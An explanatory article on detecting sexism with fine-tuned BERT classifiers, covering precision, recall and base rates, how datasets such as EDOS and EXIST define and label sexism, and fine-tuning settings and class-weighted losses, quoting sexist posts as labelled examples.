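# Detecting sexism in text with fine-tuned BERT classifiers, and how well they work on new kinds of text

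## What a sexism classifier does and how its errors are counted

A sexism classifier is a program that gives a piece of text, usually a sentence or a social media post, a sexism score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program picks a decision threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every text that scores above it. To build the classifier, people label thousands of texts as sexist or not sexist under a written definition, and a training procedure then adjusts the program until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. A flag therefore means that the text resembles the ones these people labeled sexist under that definition.

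Moderators use sexism classifiers to find posts that may break a platform's rules. Each decision matters to them, because a wrong flag can get an innocent person's post taken down. Researchers use classifiers to measure sexism in a corpus (a body of text) that is too large to read, and they care mostly about totals. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2022), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, ran a classifier over 377,808 English songs, which would take one person about three years to read full time at a minute a song.

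### From word lists to BERT

The simplest automatic method is a word list, where a program flags any text that contains a slur on the list. Anyone can see why a given post was flagged. But lists ignore context, and they miss hateful text that has no slur in it (*Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, 2021). Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues showed how much context matters in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They sampled tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced list of hate speech vocabulary, and had three or more people label each one. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the 24,802 labelled tweets. Some harmless tweets were in the sample only because the list included "bird" and "charlie".

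A list of slurs works even less well for sexism, because so much of it is politely worded. For example, a list would miss "Men are better leaders than women", which comes from one of the psychological questionnaires that Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) gathered for their work on sexism detection in *Call me sexist, but*.

A word-count model turns each text into a tally of its words, usually with extra weight for rarer ones, and training sets how strongly each word counts for or against the sexist label. When Samory and colleagues trained one on tweets, "sexist" and "girl" counted most strongly for the label. "Kat", the name of a television host, was among the words that counted most strongly against it, because the training tweets included many personal attacks on her that were nasty but often not sexist. A tally doesn't record word order. "Women are not stupid, men who say so are" and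 "Women are stupid, men who say so are not" contain exactly the same words, so a model that counts single words must give them the same score.

BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, keeps track of word order and starts with much broader exposure to English. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *BERT*, the smaller of which has 110 million parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, they ran the network over 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the word pieces at random and adjusted the parameters so that the network got better at filling the gaps. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. Neither exercise needs human labels, because the answers are in the original text.

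To fill a gap in a text well, BERT has to use the words on both sides of it. It represents each word piece as a list of 768 numbers and recalculates that list in each of twelve layers, mixing in information from the rest of the text. So "bird" ends up with different lists in a tweet about sparrows and a tweet about someone's girlfriend.

The second stage, fine-tuning, turns this general model into a classifier. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the 768 numbers it computes at the marker's position summarize the text. A new output layer multiplies them by weights to produce two totals, *s* for sexist and *n* for not sexist, and the score is e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*n*). The new layer needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Training then continues on the labelled examples, adjusting the new weights and all the old parameters together. Devlin and colleagues report that reproducing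 any of their results from the pre-trained model takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

BERT has already learned general English in pre-training, so it can learn a lot about detecting sexism from a few thousand labelled posts. Samory and colleagues found that BERT performed best on average among the methods they compared, and they suggest two likely reasons. It can connect the two halves of a comparison that are far apart in a sentence, and it treats words such as "fragile" and "delicate" as similar, so a stereotype expressed with one helps it recognise the same stereotype expressed with the other.

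For a 2023 competition described in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained several models on 14,000 labelled posts from Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and tested them on 4,000 more. A model based on word counts scored 0.49 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is explained below. A compressed version of BERT scored 0.76, and DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, scored 0.82. The best of the 84 competing teams scored 0.87.

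General toxicity scorers are a poor substitute for a sexism classifier. Perspective, the best known of them, did worse on Samory and colleagues' dataset of tweets than a list of gendered words such as "mother" and "waitress", because it responds to aggressive phrasing and a sexist opinion can be calm or even complimentary. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Researchers now also prompt general-purpose language models to detect sexism. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) tests GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, on the transcripts and captions of social media videos. Errors are counted the same way whichever kind of model is used.

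### One table of errors

Suppose human labellers have read 1,000 posts and called 100 of them sexist, and a classifier has flagged 115. The numbers here are invented. A confusion table sets the labels against the flags:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sexist | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Labelled non-sexist | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that the labellers called sexist (70 of 115, or 0.61). Recall is the share of posts labelled sexist that the classifier flags (70 of 100, or 0.70). In moderation, low precision and low recall cause different harms. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* links precision to users' freedom of expression, which wrongful removals curtail, and recall to their safety.

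The false positive rate is the share of posts labelled non-sexist that the classifier flags as sexist, here 45 of 900, or 5%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 39% (45 of 115). The second figure is much higher because there are nine times as many non-sexist posts as sexist ones.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.61 × 0.70 / (0.61 + 0.70) = 0.65

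F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, which looks respectable, but F1 is 0.18.

The same measures can be calculated for the non-sexist class by treating "not flagged" as the answer of interest. Precision is then 855 of 885, or 0.97, recall is 855 of 900, or 0.95, and F1 is 0.96. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, (0.65 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.80. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, which is (70 + 855) / 1,000, or 0.925.

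### Why accuracy misleads when sexist posts are rare

That accuracy of 0.925 is only slightly higher than the 0.90 of a program that never flags anything, which labels all 900 non-sexist posts correctly but finds no sexism. The program's macro F1 is only 0.47, because its F1 on the sexist class is zero. The same gap appears in real competition data. Of Kirk and colleagues' 4,000 test posts, 3,030 were not sexist, so answering "not sexist" every time gives an accuracy of 0.76 but a macro F1 of only 0.43.

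The problem gets worse as the base rate falls. The base rate is the true share of sexist texts in a corpus, and precision depends on it directly:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Holding the invented classifier's recall at 0.70 and its false positive rate at 0.05, and changing only the base rate, gives this:

| Base rate | Precision | F1, sexist class | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
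|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Going down the table, accuracy rises while the flags become nearly worthless. At a base rate of 1%, seven flags in eight are wrong.

Low base rates are normal outside test sets. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hate speech of all kinds averaged 0.7% of the tweets. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of online content, and sexism is only part of that. Their own data are 24% sexist because they searched for likely cases; a random sample would have contained too few to train on. When the classes are about equal in size, using accuracy as the measure does little harm. The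 winning system in a 2021 competition, described in *Sexism Prediction in Spanish and English Tweets* (de Paula, da Silva and Schlicht, 2021), scored 0.780 on both accuracy and F1 on balanced test data.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publicly report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They have had to use a common format since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) had warned that plain accuracy would be inflated because most posts break no rule, and had argued for precision and recall instead. The common format includes all three measures.

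Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover rule-breaking content in general. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015, meaning its system caught three in every two thousand violating items. If YouTube's figures all describe the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy to three decimal places.

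### Averages over classes

Macro F1 penalizes a classifier that flags nothing, but macro-averaged scores can be misread. In the invented table, precision is 0.61 on the sexist class and 0.97 on the non-sexist class, so macro-averaged precision is 0.79. Someone who took 0.79 for the share of flags that are right would expect 24 of the 115 flags to be wrong, but 45 are.

Betti and colleagues, for example, tested their classifier on 190 hand-labelled songs and report "a precision of 0.73" in their main text. The appendix shows that this is the macro average. Precision on the sexist class is 0.68, so about 32 in 100 flags on the test songs were wrong, while a reader of the main text would expect 27.

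Averages that weight each class by its size can hide poor performance on a small class. Davidson and colleagues built a classifier that sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Its overall precision was 0.91, but its precision on hate speech was only 0.44. Even with perfect precision on the other two classes, a plain average of the three would be about 0.81, so the overall figure must give more weight to the larger classes. Merely offensive tweets were by far the largest class. Precision and recall on the sexist class are therefore the relevant measures for finding or counting sexist texts.

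### From one corpus to another

All these measures describe how a classifier performs on one set of labelled texts, usually from the source corpus, the body of text that also supplied the training examples. The target corpus is the one someone wants to moderate or measure, and using the classifier there is called transfer. In the song lyrics study, the source corpus was mostly tweets and the target corpus was five decades of songs. Tweets are short and generally express their authors' own views, while songs run to dozens of lines, repeat themselves, and may be sung in the voice of a character. Davidson and colleagues had already encountered this difficulty on a small scale, since several of the tweets their classifier wrongly marked as hate speech quoted rap lyrics.

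The transfer loss is the fall in performance from source to target, and it can be large even when the target is ordinary social media. Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available hate speech detectors on three kinds of test and compared their average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. It was 87% on a suite of purpose-written test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. Part of the last drop occurred because hate speech was very rare in the random sample. A detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate, which was below 1% here. The detectors still did far better than chance, but their scores on the academic datasets poorly predicted their performance on everyday tweets.

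Two things can go wrong when a classifier is applied to a new kind of text. The base rate can change, which changes precision even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Recall and the false positive rate can also change, because the new texts use words differently, and no formula predicts by how much. A researcher who has a good test score on tweets and wants to classify several hundred thousand unread songs has to work out how much of that score still holds for the songs.

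## Defining sexism and labelling the training text

Researchers define sexism in different ways, and the definition they choose determines what a classifier detects. For example, the tweet "21st century and we are still earning 25% less than men" is a complaint about sexism. The organisers of EXIST, an annual sexism detection competition, would label it sexist because they count criticism of sexism as well as sexism itself. Kirk and colleagues counted only abuse directed at women when they labelled EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), the Reddit and Gab dataset behind their 2023 competition, so under their definition the tweet would be non-sexist. Classifiers trained on the two datasets therefore learn to treat such complaints differently, yet each can score well on its own test set.

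### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Many definitions draw on social psychology's distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism. *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) described sexism toward women as a mixture of these two attitudes. Hostile sexism is open antipathy, as in "Women are pigs", one of Kirk and colleagues' examples. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it, as in "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", which presumes that women are weak. Glick and Fiske call such beliefs sexist because they involve "viewing women stereotypically and in restricted roles" (quoted in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society).

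Glick and Fiske measured hostile and benevolent sexism with a questionnaire, in six studies with 2,250 respondents, and found that people who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. A labeller who looks only for hatred will miss a good deal of benevolent sexism, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to miss it too.

### A codebook from psychological questionnaires

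Samory and colleagues based their definition of sexism on the questionnaires psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, in which respondents agree or disagree with a series of statements. They gathered 941 statements, then removed 105 as unsuitable (for example, because they referred to a particular country) and 72 as duplicates. That left 764 statements, of which 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view. A team member with a background in social psychology sorted the 91 sexist statements from seven of the questionnaires into four categories of sexist content.

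Questionnaires measure opinions, so they contain few insults. But a tweet can be sexist without expressing an opinion about women, so Samory and colleagues added a category for sexist phrasing. The examples here are tweets they reworded slightly to protect the writers' privacy, except the last, which is their own illustration.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | How women or men ought to behave | "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games" |
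| Stereotypes and comparisons | How women and men supposedly differ | "women cannot drive, call me sexist or whatever but it is true" |
| Endorsements of inequality | Admitting inequality and defending it | "I think the whole equality thing is getting out of hand" |
| Denying inequality and rejecting feminism | Claiming that inequality is over, or opposing feminism | "forget this poison of victimhood known as feminism" |
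| Sexist phrasing | Attacking or insulting people because of their sex | "who asked you? Stupid bitch" |

Raters judge content and phrasing separately, and a text counts as sexist if either one is sexist. "Are you fucking stupid?" is rude but not sexist, because the insult has nothing to do with the target's sex.

The boundaries between the content categories are less clear than they appear in the table. When five crowdworkers sorted the same 91 statements, a majority agreed on a category for 78 of them, and that category matched the researchers' choice for 63. Nearly all the statements about behavioural expectations and stereotypes matched, but only about half did in the two categories concerning inequality, which contained few statements. These differences matter little for a classifier that only separates sexist from non-sexist text, because the majority called only one of the 91 statements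 "not sexist".

Samory and colleagues hired workers in the United States to label tweets through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker first had to label four out of five trial sentences correctly. Five workers then judged each text, at six cents a judgement, and the text counted as sexist if at least three of them said it was.

The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for the matches that guessing would produce:

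κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by guessing, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. The raters reached .82 on phrasing and .62 on content, so they found it easier to recognise a sexist insult than a sexist opinion. Most of the tweets were civil, so their labels depend mainly on the less reliable content ratings.

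### Labelling older tweets again

Much of the earlier work on sexism detection used two sets of tweets, all labelled sexist. Waseem and Hovy published the "hostile" set in 2016. They had searched Twitter over two months for keywords they had chosen and labelled the results themselves, with help from one outside annotator. Jha and Mamidi added the "benevolent" set in 2017 by searching for phrases typical of benevolent sexism.

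Samory and colleagues had raters judge 678 tweets from the hostile set and all 678 in the benevolent set. The raters found 278 of the hostile tweets sexist (41%) and 183 of the benevolent ones (27%). A classifier that reproduced the old labels perfectly would therefore have a precision of 0.41 on the hostile sample and 0.27 on the benevolent set, measured against the new labels. The raters also checked 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled neither sexist nor racist and found only 8 of them sexist, so almost all the errors they found in the old labels were tweets wrongly labelled sexist.

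In the hostile set, the earlier annotators often mistook rudeness for sexism. One tweet labelled sexist began "I'm sick of you useless ass people in my culture", which is abusive but not about women.

The new labels also have weaknesses, especially for benevolent sexism. The crowdworkers' majority verdict differed from the psychologists' classification on 21 of the 764 questionnaire statements, and most of those 21 concerned benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Raters who missed benevolent sexism in plainly worded statements probably missed some in tweets too, so the true share of sexist tweets in the benevolent set may be higher than 27%. The finding about the hostile set is more reliable.

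### Minimally edited examples

Samory and colleagues then had crowdworkers turn sexist texts into non-sexist ones with as few changes as possible. For example, a worker could edit "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall". The edited text had to make sense, and workers had to leave harmless sentences unchanged. To guide the edits, the researchers showed workers whether the original was sexist in its content or its phrasing, and which category most raters had chosen.

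The workers earned 20 cents an edit and produced 2,247 edited versions of 1,303 texts. Raters judged these by the same procedure as the originals, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that raters still found sexist. Agreement between raters was higher than for the originals, at .86 for content and .96 for phrasing.

Each edited text shares its topic and nearly all its words with a sexist one, so a classifier that has only learned to flag any mention of women will get one text of each pair wrong. The pairs are useful both as a demanding test and as training material.

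### EDOS and EXIST

EXIST, short for sEXism Identification in Social neTworks, has run since 2021. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes the tweets that its organisers still used in 2025. The table compares these tweets with EDOS and with the texts that Samory and colleagues labelled, excluding the edited versions.

| | Samory and colleagues | EDOS | EXIST tweets |
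|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 4,078 tweets and questionnaire statements | 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab | 10,034 tweets in English and Spanish |
| How chosen | Older datasets, questionnaires and a search for "call me sexist, but" | Keywords and classifier scores; on Reddit, only from communities likely to be sexist | 346 search phrases |
| Who labelled each text | Five crowdworkers | Three trained women, with experts settling disagreements | Six crowdworkers |
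| Share sexist | 44% | 24% | 45% of tweets with a majority label |
| What counts | Sexist opinions and sexist insults | Abuse directed at women because of their gender | Sexist statements, and reports or criticism of sexism |

Kirk and colleagues divided the sexist comments in EDOS into four categories and eleven finer types:

| Category | Share of sexist comments | Finer types |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9% | Threats of harm; encouraging others to do harm |
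| Derogation | 47% | Negative descriptions; expressions of hatred or disgust; dehumanising or sexually objectifying attacks |
| Animosity | 34% | Casual use of gendered slurs; gender stereotypes; backhanded compliments; condescending advice |
| Prejudiced discussion | 10% | Defending the mistreatment of individual women; defending discrimination against women as a group |

A classifier's training data may contain little benevolent sexism. Backhanded compliments, the finer type closest to Glick and Fiske's idea of it, account for 91 of the 20,000 comments, 64 of them in the training portion.

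The five EXIST categories are ideology and inequality, stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and misogyny with non-sexual violence. A tweet can belong to several. Two research groups may agree that a text is sexist but classify it differently. The tweets about "the whole equality thing" and the "poison of victimhood" belong to separate categories in Samory and colleagues' codebook, but both are examples of ideology and inequality in the EXIST guidelines.

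The larger difference is what counts as sexist. Under the EXIST definition, a tweet in which a woman describes being groped on the subway is sexist. Plaza and colleagues included such reports because women use social networks to expose sexism, and a broad label captures offline sexism as well as sexism in the posts themselves. To separate the two, annotators also recorded whether the author meant to be sexist, to report sexism or to condemn it. Of the 3,163 tweets whose intention annotators agreed on, 1,269 (40%) reported or condemned sexism.

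That 40% becomes a problem when someone trains a classifier on the yes-or-no label alone. A moderator using it to remove posts would remove victims' accounts of sexism, and a researcher using it on song lyrics would count protest songs as sexist. The narrower EDOS definition suits both purposes better, but someone studying how often women describe discrimination would find those descriptions among the non-sexist texts. If a dataset labels intention separately, a researcher can start with the broad definition and narrow it later, provided that annotators can judge intention reliably.

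The latest edition, EXIST 2026, has no text-only task. Its 8,294 items are memes and short videos, and the organisers added recordings of viewers' eye movements, heart rates and brain activity to the labels. They hope to capture reactions that people don't consciously report. The tweets collected in 2021 and 2022 are therefore still the newest EXIST data for training a classifier on text alone.

### Searching for sexist texts or sampling at random

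EDOS contains 4,854 sexist comments. If 1% of all comments were sexist, finding that many by random sampling would have meant labelling about 485,000 comments, and with three annotators per comment, that would have taken nearly 1.5 million judgements. Kirk and colleagues needed 60,000, plus the experts' rulings.

Selecting comments that are likely to be sexist saves labelling work but makes the sample unrepresentative. If most of the sexist examples come from a keyword search, a classifier can learn to detect the keyword instead of sexism. Kirk and colleagues tried to limit this by combining six methods. On each platform, they drew 1,000 comments containing a sexist keyword and 1,000 containing both a sexist keyword and a word such as "she" or "girl". They chose another 2,000 to cover the full range of scores from two programs, the toxicity scorer Perspective and a sexism classifier of their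 own. They took 1,000 more on which the two programs' scores differed by at least 0.8, which should bring in comments that are rude without being sexist, or sexist without being rude. They selected the last 5,000 using topic words combined with other Perspective scores, such as the one for attacks on identity.

Plaza and colleagues collected tweets using search phrases, but added hashtags and expressions that are less common in sexist posts so that the non-sexist tweets wouldn't all come from unrelated conversations. They took at most one tweet from each author. They drew the training and test tweets from different months, which makes it harder for a classifier to do well by memorising a passing topic.

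A search phrase can influence the labellers too. Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing "call me sexist, but". In a pilot study, labellers who saw the phrase tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, so the researchers removed it before the main labelling. Labellers still judged 60% of the 1,280 tweets sexist, a larger share than in either of the older sets.

Random sampling shows how common sexism is and what ordinary non-sexist posts look like, which no combination of searches can do. For most projects, the most practical approach is to train on texts found by searching and keep a smaller random sample for testing.

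### One label or a record of disagreement

If four of six annotators call a tweet sexist, the usual practice is to label it "sexist" and discard the two dissenting votes. The EXIST organisers also keep what they call a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer, which here is 0.67 for sexist. They score competitors against both labels. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a system for memes that learns to predict these shares.

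Majority labels discard much of the information in the annotations. Annotators split three to three on 1,229 of the 10,034 EXIST tweets, about 12%, so these tweets have no majority label. Annotators disagree more about memes. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.282 among the six annotators of each meme in the training data. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often annotators used each answer. If they answered yes and no about equally often, two annotators picked at random would have agreed on roughly 64% of the memes, compared with 50% by chance.

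Kirk and colleagues instead wrote detailed guidelines and asked annotators to apply them whatever their own views. Experts decided every case in which the three annotators disagreed. This approach suits a platform that has to enforce one rule for everybody. It also treats a misreading of the guidelines as a mistake to correct, whereas a soft label preserves it as if it were an opinion.

Expert rulings don't remove all the labelling mistakes. Two of the researchers re-read 100 test comments that all ten leading systems had got wrong, and concluded that 24 were mislabelled. These comments were unusually difficult, so the error rate in the whole dataset is probably lower. Kirk and colleagues published each annotator's labels alongside the final ones, so other researchers can study the disagreements.

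A soft label also depends on who the annotators are and how many there are. If half the population would call a tweet sexist, the share among six randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.20, so neither 0.33 nor 0.67 would be unusual. Plaza and colleagues recruited men and women from three age groups to avoid relying on one kind of reader. Kirk and colleagues chose women because women are the targets of the abuse, and all their annotators lived in the United Kingdom.

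Knowing who the annotators were doesn't reliably help a classifier predict their labels. In *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025) tried giving their systems for the 2025 competition each annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. This didn't improve XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the yes-or-no task. The best version of another of their systems did use the information, by asking a language model to judge each tweet as a person with the annotator's background.

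The choice of training label changes what a classifier's score means. A score of 0.67 from a classifier trained on majority labels estimates a 67% chance that most annotators would call the text sexist. The same score from a classifier trained on soft labels estimates that 67% of annotators would call it sexist.

### Judging a text without its context

In all three projects, labellers saw each text without the conversation around it. Samory and colleagues argue that nearly everyone will recognise some statements as sexist regardless of context, noting that their raters' verdicts matched the questionnaires on 97% of the statements. But psychologists write questionnaire statements to be understood on their own, while tweets include replies, quotations, jokes and sarcasm. Samory and colleagues also cite research showing that people's judgements depend on the sex of the speaker and the listener,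 their relationship, and what the speaker seems to intend. Their own rating form included the answer "can't tell without context".

Remarks about one woman are especially difficult to label. EDOS annotators labelled "This woman is just stupid" sexist, but Kirk and colleagues later called that a mistake because the insult wasn't about her gender. The writer might have been criticising something she did or using her to express contempt for women in general, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. Of the 24 labels Kirk and colleagues judged wrong, they considered 9 possible grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the answer.

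Kirk and colleagues left intention out of their categories because it is hard to judge from an isolated post. The EXIST results support that decision. Agreement on the memes was only about 0.19 for the author's intention, compared with 0.282 for whether the meme was sexist at all. This weakens the case for starting with a broad definition and narrowing it by intention, at least for memes.

Cultural context also matters. For *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*, Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse (2025) had bilingual experts translate texts from EDOS into Hausa, a major West African language. They had the translations relabelled according to local norms instead of keeping the British annotators' labels. They also asked native speakers to define sexism in their own words, though 87% of the participants were men. Some of the remaining errors came from missing context.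 For example, GPT-5 flagged a sentence as a sexist claim about women and the home, but the human annotators had understood it as a request for clarification.

There is still a practical argument for showing labellers only the text. Most classifiers take only the text as input, so if labellers base a label on the rest of the conversation, the classifier has no way to predict it. Showing labellers the context helps only if the classifier gets it too.

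## Fine-tuning BERT on the labelled text

To fine-tune BERT, a program runs a small batch of labelled texts through the model, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to bring the scores closer. It repeats these steps dozens to thousands of times.

### Training on one sentence

Suppose the labellers have marked the sentence "Women can't drive" as sexist. The uncased version of BERT converts it to lower case, and a program called a tokenizer splits it into word pieces from a fixed list of about 30,000. The list includes common words whole, but the tokenizer splits rarer ones, such as "mansplaining", into shorter pieces. It also separates punctuation, so the sentence becomes "women", "can", an apostrophe, "t" and "drive". BERT's special markers at the start and end bring the total to seven pieces.

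From the 768 numbers that BERT computes at the front marker, the new output layer produces the totals *s* (sexist) and *n* (not sexist). Its weights start as small random numbers, so the first totals are meaningless. If *s* is 0.2 and *n* is 0.6, the softmax formula gives:

score = e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^0.6) = 0.401

The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong this is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label:

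loss = −ln(0.401) = 0.91

For a text labelled non-sexist, the probability in the formula is 1 minus the score. The loss is 0.11 when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss far more than uncertain ones.

An algorithm called backpropagation then works out a gradient for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased. The gradient for the total *s* is the score minus 1, or −0.599. The gradient for a weight in the output layer is that figure multiplied by the number the weight acts on, so if the number is 0.5, the gradient is −0.30. The basic update rule is:

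new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.00002, the weight rises by 0.000006. Adam, the usual training method for BERT, also rescales the updates so that most are about the size of the learning rate. BERT's weights are typically a few hundredths, so one update changes them by roughly one part in a thousand.

After many updates on many texts, the same sentence might produce *s* = 1.5 and *n* = −0.7, which gives a score of 0.90 and a loss of 0.11.

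### Choosing the settings

Samory and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with its default settings, and Betti and colleagues later reused their procedure for song lyrics. Each text takes up 128 positions, each batch holds 32 texts, and training goes through the data three times (three epochs). The learning rate climbs from zero to 0.00002 over the first 10% of the updates, known as the warm-up.

"Women can't drive" fills 7 of the 128 positions, and the program fills the other 121 with padding. If a text needs more than 128, the program cuts off the end. Tweets rarely reach the limit, but a 300-word lyric would lose more than half its words. BERT accepts up to 512 pieces, though longer inputs need more memory and time.

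The program averages the gradients over a batch before each update, so a single odd or mislabelled text has little influence. Smaller batches need less memory but give noisier updates. If 24% of the training texts are sexist, as in EDOS, about a third of batches of four will contain no sexist text. This almost never happens with batches of 32.

If the learning rate is too high, the updates overwrite what BERT learned in pre-training, and the classifier may end up giving every text nearly the same score. If it is too low, the classifier barely changes from its random start, because fine-tuning involves so few updates. Samory and colleagues, for example, cut their combined dataset to 1,000 texts and trained on 70% of them. In batches of 32, those 700 texts make 22 updates per epoch, or 66 over three epochs. The same settings would make 1,314 updates on the 14,000 EDOS training comments.

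Training for too few epochs has the same effect as a low learning rate. With too many, the classifier overfits, meaning that it memorises its training texts, including any wrong labels, and gets worse on new ones. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues guarded against this with early stopping, using macro F1 on held-out tweets to decide when to stop training.

The warm-up protects the pre-trained layers from large early updates. At the start of training, the gradients mostly reflect the random weights in the output layer, so full-sized updates would change the pre-trained weights in largely arbitrary ways.

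The default settings may be too cautious for sexism detection. De Paula and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings on each of five versions of BERT, using tweets from EXIST 2021. A learning rate of 0.00005 was best for all five, but it was also the highest they tried, so a higher rate might have done better. The best number of epochs was between five and eight. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, settled on 0.000006 for the large version of DeBERTa, with up to 30 epochs.

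| | Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samory and colleagues | BERT | 0.00002 | 32 | 3 |
| De Paula and colleagues | Five versions of BERT | 0.00005 | 32 or 64 | 5 to 8 |
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.00003 | 8 | 3 |
| Khan and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.000006 | 16 | Up to 30 |

BERT needs little text cleaning. De Paula and colleagues removed stop words, the common words that older methods discard, and still won the competition they entered. But stop word lists usually include "not", "she" and "her", which a sexism classifier needs, so keeping stop words is safer. Replacing usernames and web addresses with generic placeholders, as Kirk and colleagues did, is useful because otherwise a classifier can learn that posts mentioning a particular account tend to be sexist.

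### Training when sexist texts are rare

The EDOS training set has 3,398 sexist comments and 10,602 non-sexist ones. A classifier trained on this mix gives low scores to ambiguous comments, because most such comments in the training data are non-sexist. At a threshold of 0.5, it will miss many sexist comments.

The simplest remedy is to balance the classes by sampling. Undersampling keeps all 3,398 sexist comments and an equal number of non-sexist ones, which discards 7,204 labelled comments. Oversampling keeps every comment and repeats the sexist ones about three times each, which makes them easier for the model to memorise. Samory and colleagues balanced the classes for both training and testing, so their test scores apply to a corpus that is half sexist.

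A class-weighted loss uses every comment once but multiplies its loss by a weight for its class:

weight = all texts / (number of classes × texts in this class)

In EDOS, the weight is 14,000 / (2 × 3,398) = 2.06 for the sexist class and 0.66 for the non-sexist class. If "Women can't drive" were in the EDOS training set, weighting would raise its loss from 0.91 to about 1.9. A non-sexist comment that the classifier got equally wrong would have a weighted loss of 0.60.

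Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, used a gentler version. They assumed that each extra example of a class adds less new information than the one before, and replaced the count *n* of texts in a class with an "effective number":

effective number = (1 − 0.999^*n*) / (1 − 0.999)

This cannot exceed 1,000, however many texts there are. It is 967 for the sexist comments in EDOS and almost exactly 1,000 for the non-sexist ones, so after scaling the weights are 1.02 and 0.98 and make almost no difference. The weights matter much more for the eleven finer types of sexism, where the rarest type gets about ten times the weight of the most common.

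Focal loss concentrates training on the texts that are difficult for the classifier. It multiplies the loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. In the worked example, *p* is 0.401 before training, and this factor reduces the loss from 0.91 to 0.33. Once *p* reaches 0.9, the factor reduces the loss from 0.11 to 0.001. The ratio between the losses before and after training therefore rises from about 9 to about 310. Alajmi and Pergola combined focal loss with class weights for the finer categories, and report that this raised macro F1 by 3 to 5 points.

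Focal loss can give too much weight to mislabelled texts, because it treats them as difficult examples. If annotators have wrongly labelled a harmless comment as sexist, a good classifier will give that label a low probability. Focal loss will then give the comment more weight in training, which pushes the classifier towards repeating the annotators' mistake. It therefore works better when the labels have been carefully checked.

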